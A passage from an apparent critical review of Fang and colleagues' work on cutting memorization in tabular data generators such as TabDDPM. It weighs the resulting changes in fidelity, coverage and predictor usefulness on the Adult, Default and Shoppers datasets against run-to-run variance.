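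| Match of individual columns | 97.58 ± 0.95 → 93.40 ± 3.46 | 97.08 ± 0.46 → 93.56 ± 2.89 | 98.84 ± 0.03 → 95.68 ± 2.55 |
| Coverage of the real data's variety | 44.41 ± 0.70 → 42.64 ± 1.16 | 52.57 ± 1.30 → 52.74 ± 2.67 | 51.52 ± 2.29 → 45.54 ± 1.32 |
| Usefulness for training a predictor | 76.79 ± 0.69 → 76.42 ± 0.73 | 92.17 ± 0.32 → 91.08 ± 1.18 | 91.09 ± 0.07 → 90.81 ± 0.29 |

The two-sample test measures how hard it is for a classifier to tell generated rows from real ones. Fang and colleagues write that lower classifier accuracy is better, but mark higher scores as better in their results table. The table's version fits the data, since the VAE's poor output on Shoppers scored only 21.29%.

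On Default, the two-sample score fell by 5.76 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either score. With five runs each, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The fall was about three times its standard error on Shoppers and about five times on Adult, so those two falls are much less likely to be chance.

Fang and colleagues describe the effect on data diversity and downstream performance as negligible. This is reasonable for training a predictor, where the score changed by about one point at most. But on Adult, the generated rows became less varied and more realistic, with coverage falling by six points and a separate realism score rising from 93.58% to 97.45%. Part of the fall in coverage may reflect less copying, because copies count towards coverage if the score compares outputs with the training rows.

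Fang and colleagues give no quality scores for models trained after random removal, so the losses in quality could come from training on fewer rows rather than from removing these particular rows. The losses also vary by model. For the GAN on Adult, DynamicCut reduced the memorization ratio by five points, while the two-sample score fell only from 63.64% to 61.72%, well within the variation between runs.

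Mixing columns between rows without removing any had a different drawback. On Default, it lowered TabDDPM's memorization ratio more than DynamicCut did, and the two-sample score was 94.72%, slightly above the original. But coverage fell to 38.72%, a loss of variety that a developer looking only at the two-sample score would have missed.
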